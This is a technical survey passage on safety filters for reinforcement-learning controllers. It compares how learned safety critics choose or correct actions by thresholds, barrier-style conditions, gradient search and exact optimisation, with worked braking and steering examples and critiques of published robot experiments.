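Errors that vary between actions affect both rules. Suppose the critic's error is at most $E$ for every action. An action that the critic scores at $\varepsilon$ has a true value of at least $\varepsilon-E$, so the nearest-safe rule is safe if $\varepsilon\ge E$. For the safest-action rule, let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest critic score and $a^*$ the truly safest action. The true value of $\hat a$ is at least $Q(s,\hat a)-E$, which is at least $Q(s,a^*)-E$ because $\hat a$ has the highest score. Since $Q(s,a^*)$ is at least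 the true value of $a^*$ minus $E$, the true value of $\hat a$ is at least that of $a^*$ minus $2E$. The safest-action rule is therefore safe if the best available true value is at least $2E$.

In the braking example the best value is 0.049, so the safest-action rule tolerates errors up to 0.024. With a threshold of 0.024, the nearest-safe rule tolerates the same errors and brakes at −0.73 instead of −1. At least in this state, raising the threshold can give the nearest-safe rule the same protection while interfering less with the task. If the best action in a state scores below 0.024, no action passes the threshold.

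### Jitter

Switching to the safest action can make the command flip between extremes. Suppose the task policy always proposes full acceleration towards the wall, and the controller switches to full braking whenever that proposal is unsafe. Starting from position 0.5 and speed 0.95, the mass brakes for eight steps, accelerates for one and brakes for three more. It then stays at position 0.99, while the command keeps alternating between full acceleration and full braking at every step. Every step is safe, but on a real machine this would shake the motors and achieve nothing. In the state where the switch commands −1, the nearest-safe rule commands +0.32, which is much closer to the proposal.

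The nearest-safe rule reduces this behaviour but doesn't always eliminate it. Tabbara and colleagues adopted it to reduce the jitter of hard switching, but their videos still show a robot arm jittering in front of an obstacle until it fails the task. Their task controller follows a fixed plan and keeps pushing towards the obstacle, so the filter repeatedly corrects nearly the same action. No rule that corrects actions one step at a time can find a way round the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues call such filters myopic for this reason and train the task policy together with the filter.

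### Tabbara and colleagues' comparison

Tabbara and colleagues compared the two options on simulated robot arms, using the same critics for both. A sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle" sets the safety rule for each run. In Safe Grab, the arm carries a block to a goal region while avoiding one or two named objects. In Safe Wipe, it wipes dirt off a table with the same objects present. In the two Stack Blocks tasks, it must stack three or four coloured blocks in a given order. Each task has one version where the critic receives exact positions from the simulator and another where it receives camera images, which makes eight settings.

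When a proposed action fails, the nearest-safe version scores 100 copies of the action with Gaussian noise added and, in Stack Blocks, 100 draws from the safety actor. It executes the passing candidate closest to the proposal, or the safety actor's mean action if none pass. The other version executes the safety actor's output whenever a proposal fails.

A hundred noisy copies cover a three-dimensional action space much better than a seven-dimensional one. If every copy were accepted, the nearest would typically be about 0.3 standard deviations of the noise from the proposal in Safe Wipe, which has three controls, and about one standard deviation away in the other tasks, which have seven. Small corrections are therefore hard to find in seven dimensions unless the noise is also small, but then the copies may not reach the accepted set.

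Without a filter, the arm always completed Safe Grab but collided in 76% of runs. In Safe Wipe it removed 62% of the dirt and collided in 84% of runs. In Stack Blocks the task controller always reaches for the closest block, which the experimenters made sure was the wrong one, so it scored zero. The filtered results for collisions, correct order and success are as follows.

| Task and critic input | Safety measure | Nearest-safe | Safety actor | Success, nearest-safe | Success, safety actor |
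|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab, exact state | collisions | 46% | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| Safe Grab, images | collisions | 46% | 44% | 40% | 46% |
| Safe Wipe, exact state | collisions | 48% | 38% | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| Safe Wipe, images | collisions | 72% | 66% | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| Three blocks, exact state | correct order | 82% | 98% | 48% | 54% |
| Three blocks, images | correct order | 80% | 86% | 52% | 33% |
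| Four blocks, exact state | correct order | 94% | 94% | 14% | 8% |
| Four blocks, images | correct order | 64% | 36% | 0% | 0% |

Tabbara and colleagues prefer the nearest-safe rule because its success rate was equal or higher in six of the eight settings, although it took about five times as long per step. One of those six is a tie at zero, so the rule won five of the other seven. If the two rules were equally good, one or the other would still win at least five of seven settings 45% of the time.

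The evaluation used 50 scenes per task. With that many scenes, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so gaps under about 20 points could easily be noise. The largest safety gap in either avoidance task, 14 points in Safe Grab collisions, is within that range. Over the four avoidance settings combined, the arm collided in 106 of 200 runs with the nearest-safe rule and in 104 of 200 with the safety actor.

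Two gaps stand out more. With three blocks and exact state, the safety actor respected the order in 49 scenes and the nearest-safe rule in 41. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 1.6% of the time (Fisher's exact test). With four blocks and images, the nearest-safe rule led by 32 scenes to 18, a gap that chance would match or exceed about 1% of the time. The two results favor different methods, and neither survives the usual correction for multiple tests, since the table has 14 pass/fail comparisons. The difference in success with three blocks and images, 52% against 33%, is borderline. The 33% also can't be a count out of 50, since 16 successes would be 32% and 17 would be 34%.

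If both rules ran on the same 50 scenes, a paired comparison could detect smaller differences, but it requires the result from each scene. Tabbara and colleagues also list a single training seed, so the results may depend on the particular critics that training produced.

The stacking tasks have another problem as a test of the selection rule. Their safety margin is positive only while the gripper is within about 5 cm of the correct block, so it is negative at the start of every stage. The critic's training target can never exceed the current margin. Until the gripper gets that close, an exact critic would therefore reject every candidate, and the nearest-safe version would execute the safety actor's mean action. If the trained critics behave like this, the two clearest gaps in the table come from settings where the nearest-safe rule rarely had a candidate to choose.

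Both filters performed so poorly in Safe Wipe that the choice of rule is not the main problem. They reduced the dirt removed from 62% to under 9%, and the arm still collided in at least 38% of runs. Any difference between the rules was much less clear.

### Limiting how fast the safety value may fall

A fixed threshold ignores how safe the system is now. It lets the safety value fall from a comfortable level to the threshold in a few steps and then demands a hard correction. Another condition compares the action's score with the safety value of the current state:

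$$Q(s,a)\ \ge\ \beta\,V(s), \qquad V(s)=\max_{a'}Q(s,a'),\quad 0\le\beta\le1.$$

The action must preserve at least a fraction $\beta$ of the current safety value $V(s)$. The controller can approximate $V(s)$ by scoring the safety actor's output.

This condition comes from control barrier functions, which limit how fast a safety certificate may decrease over time. In *State-action control barrier functions*, He, Shi and colleagues (2023) proposed certificates that score the action as well as the state, to make the filter's optimisation fast enough to solve online. *Safety with Agency* (2025) uses a learned critic in the condition above, with $\beta=0.7$, in a filter that corrects a human driver.

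At $\beta=0$ the condition is the same as a threshold of zero, and at $\beta=1$ only the safest action passes. Under the nearest-safe rule, raising $\beta$ moves the choice from the nearest safe action toward the safest one. In the braking example, the mass brakes at −0.474 for $\beta=0$, at −0.839 for $\beta=0.7$ and at −1 for $\beta=1$.

The condition also changes when the braking starts. Put the mass five coasting steps earlier, at position 0.025 with speed 0.95, and let the task policy propose coasting throughout. The nearest-safe rule with an exact critic gives these accelerations:

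| Step | 1–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.47 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $\beta=0.7$ | 0 | −0.24 | −0.45 | −0.59 | −0.69 | −0.76 | −0.81 |

With $\beta=0.7$, the safety value can lose at most 30% per step, so it can shrink towards zero but never reach it, and the mass never hits the wall. As long as $V(s)$ is not negative, at least one action always passes the filter, because the safest action scores exactly $V(s)$, which is at least $\beta V(s)$. If the best available action scores −0.1, the condition requires at least −0.07 and no action passes. A lemma in *Safety with Agency* claims that a passing action exists in all states, but this is true only in states where $V(s)$ is not negative. The follow-up *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* includes this restriction. It also replaces $\beta V(s)$ with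 any increasing function of $V(s)$ that is zero at zero and never exceeds $V(s)$.

A critic that is too optimistic does less harm at first under this condition, because the error appears on both sides of the inequality. If every score is too high by $c$, the true score is still at least $\beta V(s) - (1-\beta)c$. For the mass at 0.5 and an error of 0.01, the true value is at least 0.031, compared with −0.01 under the zero threshold. However, repeating the condition at every step lets the true value drift down towards $-c$, the lowest value the zero threshold allows in one step.

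*Safety with Agency* solves the minimisation online by placing 2,000 candidates on the straight line between the driver's action and the safety actor's action. The filter picks the passing candidate nearest to the driver's action. A search over the whole action space was not safe enough in practice. Searching along the line helps because one end is the safety actor's action, which passes in any safe state if the actor is exact. However, this search may not find the smallest correction. If only one joint of a seven-joint arm endangers anybody, the smallest correction changes that joint alone, while moving along the line pulls all seven joints towards the safety actor's pose.

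In the experiment, 83 people drove in a racing simulator with unknown dynamics, either without help, with this filter, or with a conventional filter that switches to the safety actor. Compared with no help, this filter improved safety and satisfaction without reducing drivers' sense of control or comfort. Drivers also reported more control, comfort and satisfaction with it than with the conventional filter, and it was about as robust. The smoothness of the corrections therefore mattered to drivers, which can't be learned from collision counts alone.

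The follow-up adds a bounded disturbance $d$, such as a push, to the critic's inputs and requires the condition to hold for the worst disturbance. Searching for that disturbance for every candidate action would put one search inside another, so a second trained network predicts it. In a simulated pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of upright, the set of states that the learned critic rated safe nearly matched the exact safe set computed on a grid, and was much larger than the sets from two hand-designed certificates. The experimenters ran each of the three methods 20 times, starting near the edge of that method's own set, and none failed.

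The harder test was a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joint commands. An adversary pushed its torso with up to 50 newtons, and a trial failed if a corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. Over 50 trials per method, the robot stayed safe in 100% with the new filter, 38% with a switch to the safety actor, and 16% with no filter. With the switch, control also went back and forth between the two policies so much that the robot often made little progress.

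These gaps are far too large to be noise, unlike most of those in Tabbara and colleagues' table, but they have more than one possible cause. The new filter differs from the switch in both its condition and its selection rule, and no version combined a fixed threshold with the nearest-safe rule to separate the two effects. The test also used the same adversary network that the new filter uses to predict pushes, which gave that filter an advantage. The paper describes how the filter handles the disturbance online but not how it searches the 12 joint commands.

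### When no candidate passes

If every candidate fails the safety check, neither the nearest-safe rule nor the highest-task-value rule can select an action, and the usual fallback is the candidate with the best safety score. Zhang and colleagues instead train a correction network on a loss that stays defined when no action passes and, in that case, favours the least harmful one.

Whether this fallback is good enough depends on why the search found no accepted action. The accepted set may be empty, or the search may have missed the actions in it.

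An empty set of safe actions can mean that harm is unavoidable. If the mass is at 0.5 with speed 1.05, no action can stop it before the wall. Full braking still reduces the impact speed from 1.05 to 0.32, so the choice of action matters a lot. A reachability critic ranks actions sensibly here if its margin function measures how bad a failure is. A failure-probability critic scores a certain crash only by how soon it happens, so it ranks the action that delays the crash longest as the least bad, even if the later crash is more violent.

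The set can also be empty because the threshold is too strict. In the braking example, no acceleration passes a threshold of 0.06, since even the highest-scoring action, full braking, scores only 0.049. But 26% of the acceleration range is safe, and full braking avoids the wall.

A missed set is the more dangerous case, because the least bad candidate may be unsafe while a safe action exists. For example, if a policy proposes accelerations around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, there is a 41% chance that 100 draws from it all fail, as computed earlier. The hardest braking among those failed draws is typically about −0.43. Executing it makes a collision certain, although full braking would still have prevented it.

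The controller can guard against this by always adding the safety actor's action to the candidates, which requires one pass through the actor and one more score. If the action passes, the controller has at least one accepted action. Tabbara and colleagues' fallback has a similar effect, since the actor's action may pass where 100 copies of a bad proposal all fail. Neither method helps if the actor is wrong too. When two obstacles stood close together, their safety actor often steered the arm away from one and into the other. We can't tell from those failures alone whether there was a safe way between the obstacles.

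Sampling can prove that the accepted set is not empty by finding a member, but it can't prove that the set is empty. That requires a bound on how fast the critic's score can change between the actions it has scored. In the braking example, the score changes by at most 0.11 per unit of acceleration. On a grid with a spacing of 0.1, every action is within 0.05 of a grid point, so no score can exceed the best grid score by more than 0.0055. If the best grid score is more than 0.0055 below the threshold, the set is empty. The same grid for seven joints has 1.8 billion points. The insulin controller doesn't need this bound because it scores every dose on its fixed list, although a dose between two entries might pass when none on the list does.

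If the search keeps missing acceptable actions, it needs better candidates. But if the accepted set is often empty, more candidates won't help, and the filter has to intervene earlier, for instance by limiting how fast the safety value may fall.

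## Gradient steps, and critics with several peaks

Random drawing discards a candidate that fails, although the controller could use the critic to improve it. The critic is a differentiable neural network, so the controller can compute the gradient of the score with respect to the action, $\nabla_a Q(s,a)$, which measures how the score would change if each coordinate of the action moved slightly. It does this with the same backpropagation used in training, but holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the action.

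For a reachability critic, one step of gradient search is

$$a^{k+1} = \text{clip}\big(a^k + \eta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a^k)\big).$$

The step size is $\eta$, and clipping keeps each coordinate within its limits. If the critic predicts failure probability, the plus sign becomes a minus. The search usually starts at the proposed action and stops when the score passes the threshold or after a maximum number of steps. *CAQL* (Ryu, Chow and colleagues, 2019), a method for Q-learning with continuous actions, also stops when the score changes by less than a small tolerance between steps. In a safety search, that rule can stop at an action that still fails the threshold.

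The search depends heavily on the step size $\eta$. In the braking example, the slope of the exact critic is about −0.1 everywhere. Starting from coasting with $\eta=1$, the search passes a threshold of zero after five steps, at an action of −0.490. With $\eta=0.1$ it needs about 49 steps. With $\eta=20$ the first step goes past the braking limit and is clipped to full braking.

### The linear safety layer

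Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, avoided the iteration by learning a model that is linear in the action. They assumed that the system reports safety signals $\bar c_i(s)$, such as a temperature or a position, and that each signal must stay below a limit $C_i$. A small network reads the state and outputs a vector $g_i(s)$ with one entry per action coordinate. The predicted signal at the next step is

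$$\bar c_i(s') \approx \bar c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a.$$

The smallest change to the proposed action that respects the predicted limit then has a closed-form solution:

$$a = a_{\text{prop}} - \lambda_i\, g_i(s), \qquad \lambda_i = \left[\frac{\bar c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a_{\text{prop}} - C_i}{g_i(s)^\top g_i(s)}\right]^+.$$

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero, so an action already within the limit stays unchanged. With several signals, the layer applies only the correction with the largest $\lambda_i$. This is exact if at most one limit requires a correction at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for a robot avoiding obstacles, since usually only the closest obstacle matters.

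The same formula can correct an action on a safety critic, with the critic's gradient at the proposed action in place of $g_i$. In the braking example, correcting from coasting gives −0.4625, where the exact critic's value is −0.001. This action just misses the threshold because the exact critic is concave (it curves downwards), so its tangent line lies above it and overestimates its value. A second linear correction gives −0.4737, which agrees with the true boundary to four decimal places.

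Dalal and colleagues' model looks only one step ahead, which is a problem for anything with momentum. Suppose the signal is the mass's position and the limit is 0.9, which is 0.1 short of the wall. If the mass is coasting at a speed of 0.95, the first correction comes at position 0.88. The formula then gives an acceleration of −15, fifteen times what the motor can deliver, and even with full braking the mass hits the wall at a speed of 0.81. A fixed margin would have to cover the braking distance at the highest speed, which is about 0.45 for this mass. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that inertia requires slack in the limits.

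They tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which the agent either sets a ball's velocity directly or fires a spaceship's thrusters between walls. The network $g$ had 10 hidden neurons and was trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Over ten random seeds per task, evaluation episodes with the layer had no violations. The same learning algorithm with a penalty near the walls instead of the layer often violated the limits, even with the best of six penalty margins. In the spaceship tasks, only the version with the layer learned to reach the target.

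The prediction error was a poor guide to how well the layer worked. The network fitted the data better when each training episode repeated one random action throughout than when each episode used a new random action at every step, but the resulting layer performed worse.

Dalal and colleagues first tried gradient descent on a full network that takes both state and action. It corrected actions to safe ones, but they dropped it for four reasons. It takes a lot of computation at every step, it needs a tuned penalty weight for each constraint, and it can end in a local minimum. Its gradient entries also differ by orders of magnitude between action coordinates, which makes the step size hard to choose.

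### Repeating the correction on the critic

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, took the iterative route anyway, with a method called the Unrolling Safety Layer (USL). Its critic $Q_c$ estimates the discounted number of future violations, so lower is safer, and its threshold is $\delta=0.1$. The update is

$$a^{k+1} = a^k - \frac{\eta}{Z_k}\,\nabla_a \big[Q_c(s,a^k)-\delta\big]^+,$$

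where $Z_k$ is the largest absolute entry of the gradient. Dividing by it means that the most sensitive coordinate always moves by exactly $\eta$ and the others move in proportion. This removes the dependence on the gradient's overall size. With $\eta=0.05$ and at most 20 steps, no coordinate can move further than 1, half of its range from −1 to 1. Once the action passes, the bracket and its gradient are zero. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so the program has to stop there.

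USL also changes the training of the task policy. It adds a penalty of $\kappa=5$ times the critic's excess over the threshold, so that the policy's own proposals are already close to safe. Zhang and colleagues compared the two parts on a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit of 1.5 m/s and on a quadrotor that must follow a path without leaving a marked area:

| | Speed limit: steps in violation | Speed limit: task return | Path tracking: steps in violation | Path tracking: task return |
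|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training penalty and gradient steps | 0.63% | 966 | 0.09% | 241.7 |
| Training penalty only | 5.05% | 1,016 | 0.49% | 242.3 |
| Gradient steps only | 38.87% | 989 | 0.62% | 211.9 |
| Neither | 95.34% | 1,382 | 24.20% | 244.8 |

The main results give a violation rate of 48.40% for the unconstrained quadrotor, exactly twice the rate in this comparison, so steps were probably counted differently in the two analyses. This doesn't affect the ranking of the four versions.

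Gradient steps alone did badly on the speed limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the unconstrained action starting too far from a safe one. The critic may be another cause. Its training target takes the next action from the uncorrected policy, as in SQRL. If that policy breaks the speed limit on 95% of steps, the critic predicts many violations even after a cautious first action. Probably no action then scores below 0.1, so the search fails.

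On the speed-limit task, the linear layer violated the limit on 12.7% of steps, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to linearization errors and the one-step horizon. The benchmark also gave every method a cost of 0 or 1 instead of a continuous signal. A linear model fits a signal that jumps from 0 to 1 poorly, so this benchmark is harder for the linear layer than its original setting.

USL still appears in recent work. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, describes the USL update in an appendix, next to a rule that hands control to a recovery policy.

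### Gradient steps on a running robot

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used gradient search on a four-legged robot that runs at up to 3.1 m/s. Its state-value network takes the robot's velocity, the goal's position and the distances to obstacles along 11 rays, and predicts whether the robot's fast running policy will reach the goal without a collision. Lower values are safer.

A state value normally can't compare actions without a model of the dynamics. He et al. avoided this problem by searching over velocity commands (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate). They assumed that a separate recovery policy reaches the commanded velocity quickly, so the controller can replace the current velocity with the command in the network's input and read off the predicted risk.

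When the current state scores above −0.05, the controller searches for the command that brings the robot closest to its goal within 0.05 s, among those the network scores below −0.05. It uses gradient descent with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the safety constraint that sets how much the search favors safety over getting closer to the goal. Five steps from the current velocity are enough.

In simulation, the robot had to cross a 5.5 m by 4 m area with eight obstacles. It collided in 5.7% of episodes with this system and in 21.7% without it. Most of the avoided collisions became timeouts, which rose from 1.0% to 15.2%, so the success rate rose only from 77.3% to 79.1%. The real robot succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 runs at each of three test sites. No experiment replaced the gradient search with another search, so the results support the whole system, including the value network and the recovery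 policy, but don't show how much the gradient search contributed.

### An obstacle straight ahead

Braking is an easy case because harder braking is always safer. Suppose instead that a car approaches an obstacle straight ahead and chooses a steering command between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Steering at or below −0.4 or at or above 0.4 avoids the obstacle, and everything in between hits it. A simple reachability critic with this property is

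$$Q(a) = a^2 - 0.16.$$

With a threshold of zero, the accepted set is two separate intervals, from −1 to −0.4 and from 0.4 to 1. Steering at −0.5 or 0.5 is safe, but the average of the two, 0, drives straight into the obstacle. Any method that averages good actions can make this mistake, including cross-entropy search when its best candidates lie in both intervals.

Gradient steps do well on this critic. They move a proposal of 0.1 right to 0.4 and a proposal of −0.1 left to −0.4. They fail at exactly 0, the most dangerous command, because the slope there is zero and the search doesn't move. Proposals close to 0 are also a problem, because sensor noise can flip them from right to left between control steps. The correction then flips from 0.4 to −0.4, and a car that responds slowly keeps going roughly straight.

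A linear model fitted to all actions at once is much worse. If the training data for this state contain only right turns, spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best straight-line fit to the critic is $a - 0.327$. A proposal of −0.3 needs only slightly more left steering, but this line gives a correction to the right, to 0.327, which crosses the whole obstacle region and still ends in a collision. If the data cover both sides evenly, the best line is flat and gives no direction.

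Gradient steps on the full critic can also go wrong if it has a local peak in the unsafe region. Replace the obstacle with two posts whose gap is slightly too narrow for the car. Driving straight scrapes both posts, which is less bad than hitting one squarely. A critic for this situation could be

$$Q(a) = a^2 - 0.16 + 0.12\,e^{-100a^2}.$$

| Steering | 0 | 0.1 | 0.158 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
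| Score | −0.040 | −0.106 | −0.125 | −0.118 | −0.070 | 0 | 0.090 |

The safe commands are the same as before, but now there is a small peak at 0, straight ahead, that fails the threshold. With small steps, a search that starts within 0.158 of 0 climbs to this peak and stays there. With USL's step size of 0.05, a proposal of 0.1 reaches 0 in two steps, while a proposal of 0.17 reaches a safe command, 0.42, in five.

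The linear correction fails here too. At 0.1, the tangent rises towards the gap and reaches zero at −0.055, but the critic's score there is −0.068. The nearest safe command is 0.4, in the opposite direction.

When the task is to drive straight, the task policy mostly proposes commands from which the search gets stuck. If its proposals have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, then for about 88% of them the search ends at the peak at 0.

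### Peaks, ripples and flat regions

The two-post peak comes from the environment, so even a perfect critic would have it. Ordinary Q-functions for hard tasks also have such peaks. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) plotted them in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* for simulated pendulums and a hopping robot in which some ranges of the action are unsafe. They also point to tasks such as inserting a peg, where only a small region of actions scores well.

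Jain and colleagues explain why gradient steps on an action can get stuck at a poor local optimum, even though neural network training usually finds a good solution despite having many local optima. A network's many weights often give training a way out of a bad region, but an action has only a few coordinates, and the task determines the shape of the score over them.

A learned critic can also have ripples that don't reflect real differences in safety, because training constrains its scores only near the actions in the data. Training a second critic from a different random initialization can help tell ripples from real peaks, since ripples tend to move and real peaks should stay in place. Smoothing the critic helps against ripples, but smoothing away the dip between two safe sides of an obstacle would make the critic rate actions that hit the obstacle as safe.

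The training labels can also create false optima. He et al. first labeled each state as a collision or not, and their value network then had local minima directly in front of obstacles, where the score should have been high. They softened the label so that it rises in stages over the last ten time steps before a collision. The robot collided in 5.7% of episodes with this change and 14.7% without it.

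Yes/no labels also produce flat regions. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* studies camera-based robots whose images people label as failures or not. A classifier trained on these labels serves as the safety margin, which is nearly constant on each side of the failure boundary and jumps at the boundary. A critic that learns from this margin gives nearly the same high score to most actions until failure is imminent. For a simulated car steering around two obstacles, all the sampled actions had similarly high values. With a smoother margin, about half scored visibly lower.

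A gradient search hardly moves where the critic is nearly flat. USL's normalization stretches even a tiny gradient to a full step, but the direction of that gradient may be mostly noise. Normalization does help when the flatness comes only from the output layer. A failure-probability critic often ends in a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that keeps its output between 0 and 1. At an output of 0.99, the sigmoid shrinks the gradient about 25 times more than at 0.5, but it doesn't change the gradient's direction.

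The paper proposes training the margin with a gradient penalty that pushes its slope towards a chosen constant along straight lines between safe and failed states. This requires no extra labels. In the car simulation, the penalty reduced the margin's largest change in a single time step from 1.2 to 0.17, and the margin classified failures about as accurately as before.

A theorem in the paper bounds the steepness of the value function by a constant times the steepness of the margin. A smooth margin is therefore enough to make the value function smooth. The paper concludes that a smooth margin is also necessary, but that doesn't follow from an upper bound. The theorem also requires $\gamma L_f<1$, where $L_f$ measures how much one step of the dynamics can spread two nearby states apart. For the point mass $L_f$ is about 1.05, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the theorem doesn't apply even to the braking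 example.

The robot experiment is stronger evidence. A robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling, in 60 trials per method. With the gradient penalty, the filter led to a safe lift in 80% of trials, compared with 38% without it. Neither version spilled anything, but the filter without the penalty often stalled. In one of the three starting positions, the filter succeeded in every trial with the penalty and in none without it. The arm has seven action dimensions, and its filter samples thousands of candidate actions instead of following gradients, because the optimization problem is generally nonconvex. A flat critic therefore hurts sampling as well as gradient steps.

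### Starting from several actions

The simplest protection against local peaks is to run the gradient search from several starting points and keep the best result. In the two-post example, a search started uniformly at random over the whole range gets stuck 16% of the time, so three such searches all get stuck 0.4% of the time. If the starts come from the policy that favors driving straight, it takes 38 to have a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. The starts should therefore cover the action range, or at least include some far from the proposal.

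Gradient steps also make each draw more likely to lead to a safe action. In this example, a uniform draw is safe 60% of the time, but taking gradient steps from it leads to a safe action 84% of the time, because the draw only has to land on a slope that rises to an accepted peak. The advantage should be larger when the accepted set is small and the slopes around it are wide.

A safety actor has the same weakness as a single gradient search, because it learns by following the critic's gradient. Jain and colleagues show an actor on a simulated pendulum that settled on a local peak of the final Q-function, although a better action existed. They measure the shortfall as the gap between the best available score and the score of the actor's action. Their remedy, SAVO, trains several actors and executes whichever action the critic scores highest, so the executed action can't score lower than the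 first actor's.

Simply adding noise to the first actor's output would also produce several candidates, but Jain and colleagues note that this isn't sufficient in high-dimensional action spaces. SAVO instead trains each further actor on a modified critic. If $a^\dagger$ is an action that an earlier actor has found, the next actor climbs

$$\Psi(s,a) = \max\{Q(s,a),\,Q(s,a^\dagger)\}.$$

This raises every lower score to the score of $a^\dagger$, so smaller peaks disappear. In the two-post example, let the first actor output 0, with a score of −0.04. The modified critic is then constant between −0.346 and 0.346 and rises only outside that range. The false peak is gone, but an actor that starts in that range has no gradient to follow. SAVO therefore trains another network to approximate $\Psi$ smoothly, so some gradient remains.

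Jain and colleagues report that SAVO finds optimal actions more often than other actor designs on locomotion, robot-hand and recommendation tasks. The critics in those tasks estimate task reward, so the results don't show how often a safety actor gets stuck on an unsafe peak, which depends on the states the robot visits. In the two-post example, the actor could get stuck in most of those states if the task policy tends to drive straight at the gap.

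### Exact maximization

A solver can find the highest score exactly if the critic is a ReLU network, a common type in which each neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, $z=\max\{0, w^\top x + b\}$. Once we know which neurons are on (nonzero), the whole network is a linear function of the action, and maximizing a linear function over a box is easy. The hard part is finding which neurons are on at the maximum.

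Ryu and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable $\zeta$ that is 0 or 1, along with the constraints

$$z \ge w^\top x + b,\quad z\ge 0,\quad z \le w^\top x + b - M^-(1-\zeta),\quad z\le M^+\zeta.$$

Here $M^+$ and $M^-$ are the largest and smallest values that $w^\top x+b$ can take. The constraints force $z=0$ when $\zeta=0$ and $z=w^\top x+b$ when $\zeta=1$. The controller fixes the state, and the solver searches over the action and the on/off variables.

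For example, two ReLU neurons can represent a critic for the single obstacle, $Q(a)=\max\{0,a\}+\max\{0,-a\}-0.4=|a|-0.4$. The first neuron is on for right turns and the second for left turns. The highest score on each side is 0.6, at $a=1$ and $a=-1$. To find the safe action closest to a proposal of 0.1, the solver compares 0.4 on the right with −0.4 on the left and picks 0.4. It can't get stuck, because it accounts for every combination of on and off neurons.

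The solver also keeps an upper bound on the score of any action it hasn't ruled out. If this bound falls below the threshold, no action passes, which sampling can't prove. A filter can stop as soon as it finds an action that passes or the bound drops below the threshold, so it doesn't need the exact maximum.

The problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A critic with two hidden layers of 256 neurons has up to 512 on/off variables. Practical solvers rule out most combinations early, and neurons that stay on or off for every possible action need no variable. Still, the time varies from state to state, so a controller with a fixed deadline can't count on the solver finishing. Ryu and colleagues say that an interrupted solver has often already found a good action. The method also needs piecewise-linear activation functions, or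 further approximations for other kinds.

Ryu and colleagues used the solver mostly to compute training targets. They report that this produced better policies than gradient ascent or cross-entropy search did when the network was large enough to represent the Q-function well. Their method, CAQL, also outperformed policy-based algorithms, often by a wide margin, when the action limits were tight. Their critics estimate task reward, so these results show that approximate maximization can hurt learning but don't measure its effect on safety.

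### Critics with a single peak

The other way to make the maximum easy to find is to restrict the shape of the critic. Normalized advantage functions make the critic quadratic in the action:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) - \tfrac12\,(a-\mu(s))^\top P(s)\,(a-\mu(s)).$$

Networks output the peak height $V(s)$, the peak position $\mu(s)$ and a positive definite matrix $P(s)$, which makes the score fall in every direction from $\mu(s)$. The controller can therefore choose $\mu(s)$ without a search, at least if $\mu(s)$ lies within the action limits. Input-convex neural networks are more flexible. Their output is convex in the action, so its negative is a concave critic, which can have any upside-down bowl shape. A gradient search with suitable steps reaches the global maximum of such a critic from any start.

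The accepted set of a concave critic is convex, so any average of two accepted actions is also accepted. For the obstacle straight ahead, a concave critic that accepts −0.5 and 0.5 must also accept 0. To be safe in this state, it must reject every action on at least one side.

Ordinary training won't make it do so. Suppose the data cover steering evenly from −1 to 1 and training minimizes the squared error to $a^2-0.16$. This target curves upwards, so the best concave fit is a straight line, and by symmetry the line is flat, with value $\tfrac13-0.16\approx0.173$. Every command then passes a threshold of zero, including the one that drives straight into the obstacle, so the search is trivial but doesn't rule out any unsafe command.

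The restriction does no harm where the true critic is concave, as in the braking example. Dalal and colleagues' linear model is a stricter version of the same idea, since it accepts, for each signal, every action on one side of a flat boundary. Ryu and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both warn that restricted critics can perform poorly when the task doesn't have the assumed shape. For a safety critic, the direction of the error also matters, because rejecting one of two safe sides only limits the task, while accepting the unsafe actions between them causes a collision.

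### Weighting the correction by curvature

A quadratic approximation can also improve the choice among safe actions, without replacing the safety check. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, apply it to the task Q-function. Instead of the safe action closest to the proposal in the ordinary sense, their filter minimizes

$$(a-a_{\text{prop}})^\top W(s)\,(a-a_{\text{prop}}), \qquad W(s) = -\nabla_a^2 Q_{\text{task}}(s,a_{\text{prop}}).$$

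The matrix $W$ contains the negated second derivatives of the task value. This is the weighting needed for the cart with two motors, where the filter gives −0.19 and −0.76, the same answer as the highest-task-value rule. Lin and Xu prove that the filter and the rule always agree if the task value is exactly quadratic around its peak.

For other task values, they show that the loss compared with the best safe action is at most $L_2D^3/(3\mu^3)$. Here $L_2$ limits how quickly the curvature changes, $D$ limits the weighted size of the correction, and $\mu^2$ is the smallest curvature in any direction. Doubling $D$ makes the bound eight times larger, so the guarantee is most useful for small corrections. Errors in a learned $W$ add another term to the bound.

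The task Q-function has to be smooth for this to work. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and so $W$ would be zero too. Lin and Xu instead learn a Q-function from hand-designed smooth features, with training penalties that keep its curvature in the right direction.

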